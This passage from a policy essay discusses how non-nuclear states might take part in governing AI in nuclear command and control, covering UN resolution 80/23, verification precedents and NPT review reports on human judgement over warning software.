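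They can also point out that states without nuclear weapons took the subject to the General Assembly, while the P5 had not produced a joint statement on AI. In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) regard the resulting resolution as a platform for gradually developing norms and confidence-building measures. Without outside pressure, the nuclear powers might not have published even the little they have.

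The nuclear powers would reply that other countries cannot regulate equipment they have never operated, and that officials say less when more people are listening. There is some truth in this. A Russian officer might tell an American colleague in private how his side handles a false alarm, but not in front of a hundred delegations. Still, this does not justify excluding other countries from everything. Norwegian scientists did some of the most useful work on checking warheads, although Norway has none, and about thirty countries practised inspections without learning how to build a bomb. Countries without nuclear weapons could similarly join mock exercises, help test methods and serve on a scientific panel.

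Some of these states have a deeper objection, which is that a principle of human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. Their officials have said this in closed meetings, according to Su and colleagues. A nuclear strike would be just as destructive if a leader had considered it carefully. Drafters could add a sentence saying that the rule does not accept or permit any nuclear use, and resolution 80/23 partly did this by asking for human control only until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. This will not satisfy a government that regards every discussion of safer nuclear weapons as a distraction from abolishing them. But the weapons will exist for some time, and states that want to abolish them also have an interest in preventing their use by mistake.

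Kimball's standing group would let these governments question the nuclear powers regularly, if the powers agreed to come. Two of the national reports from the 2026 review conference differ on an important point, since the American one mentions how the president is informed and the Russian sentence on human judgement does not. Without waiting for the group, any delegation could ask Russia at the next NPT meeting whether its "decisive role" for humans includes checking the warning software's output.
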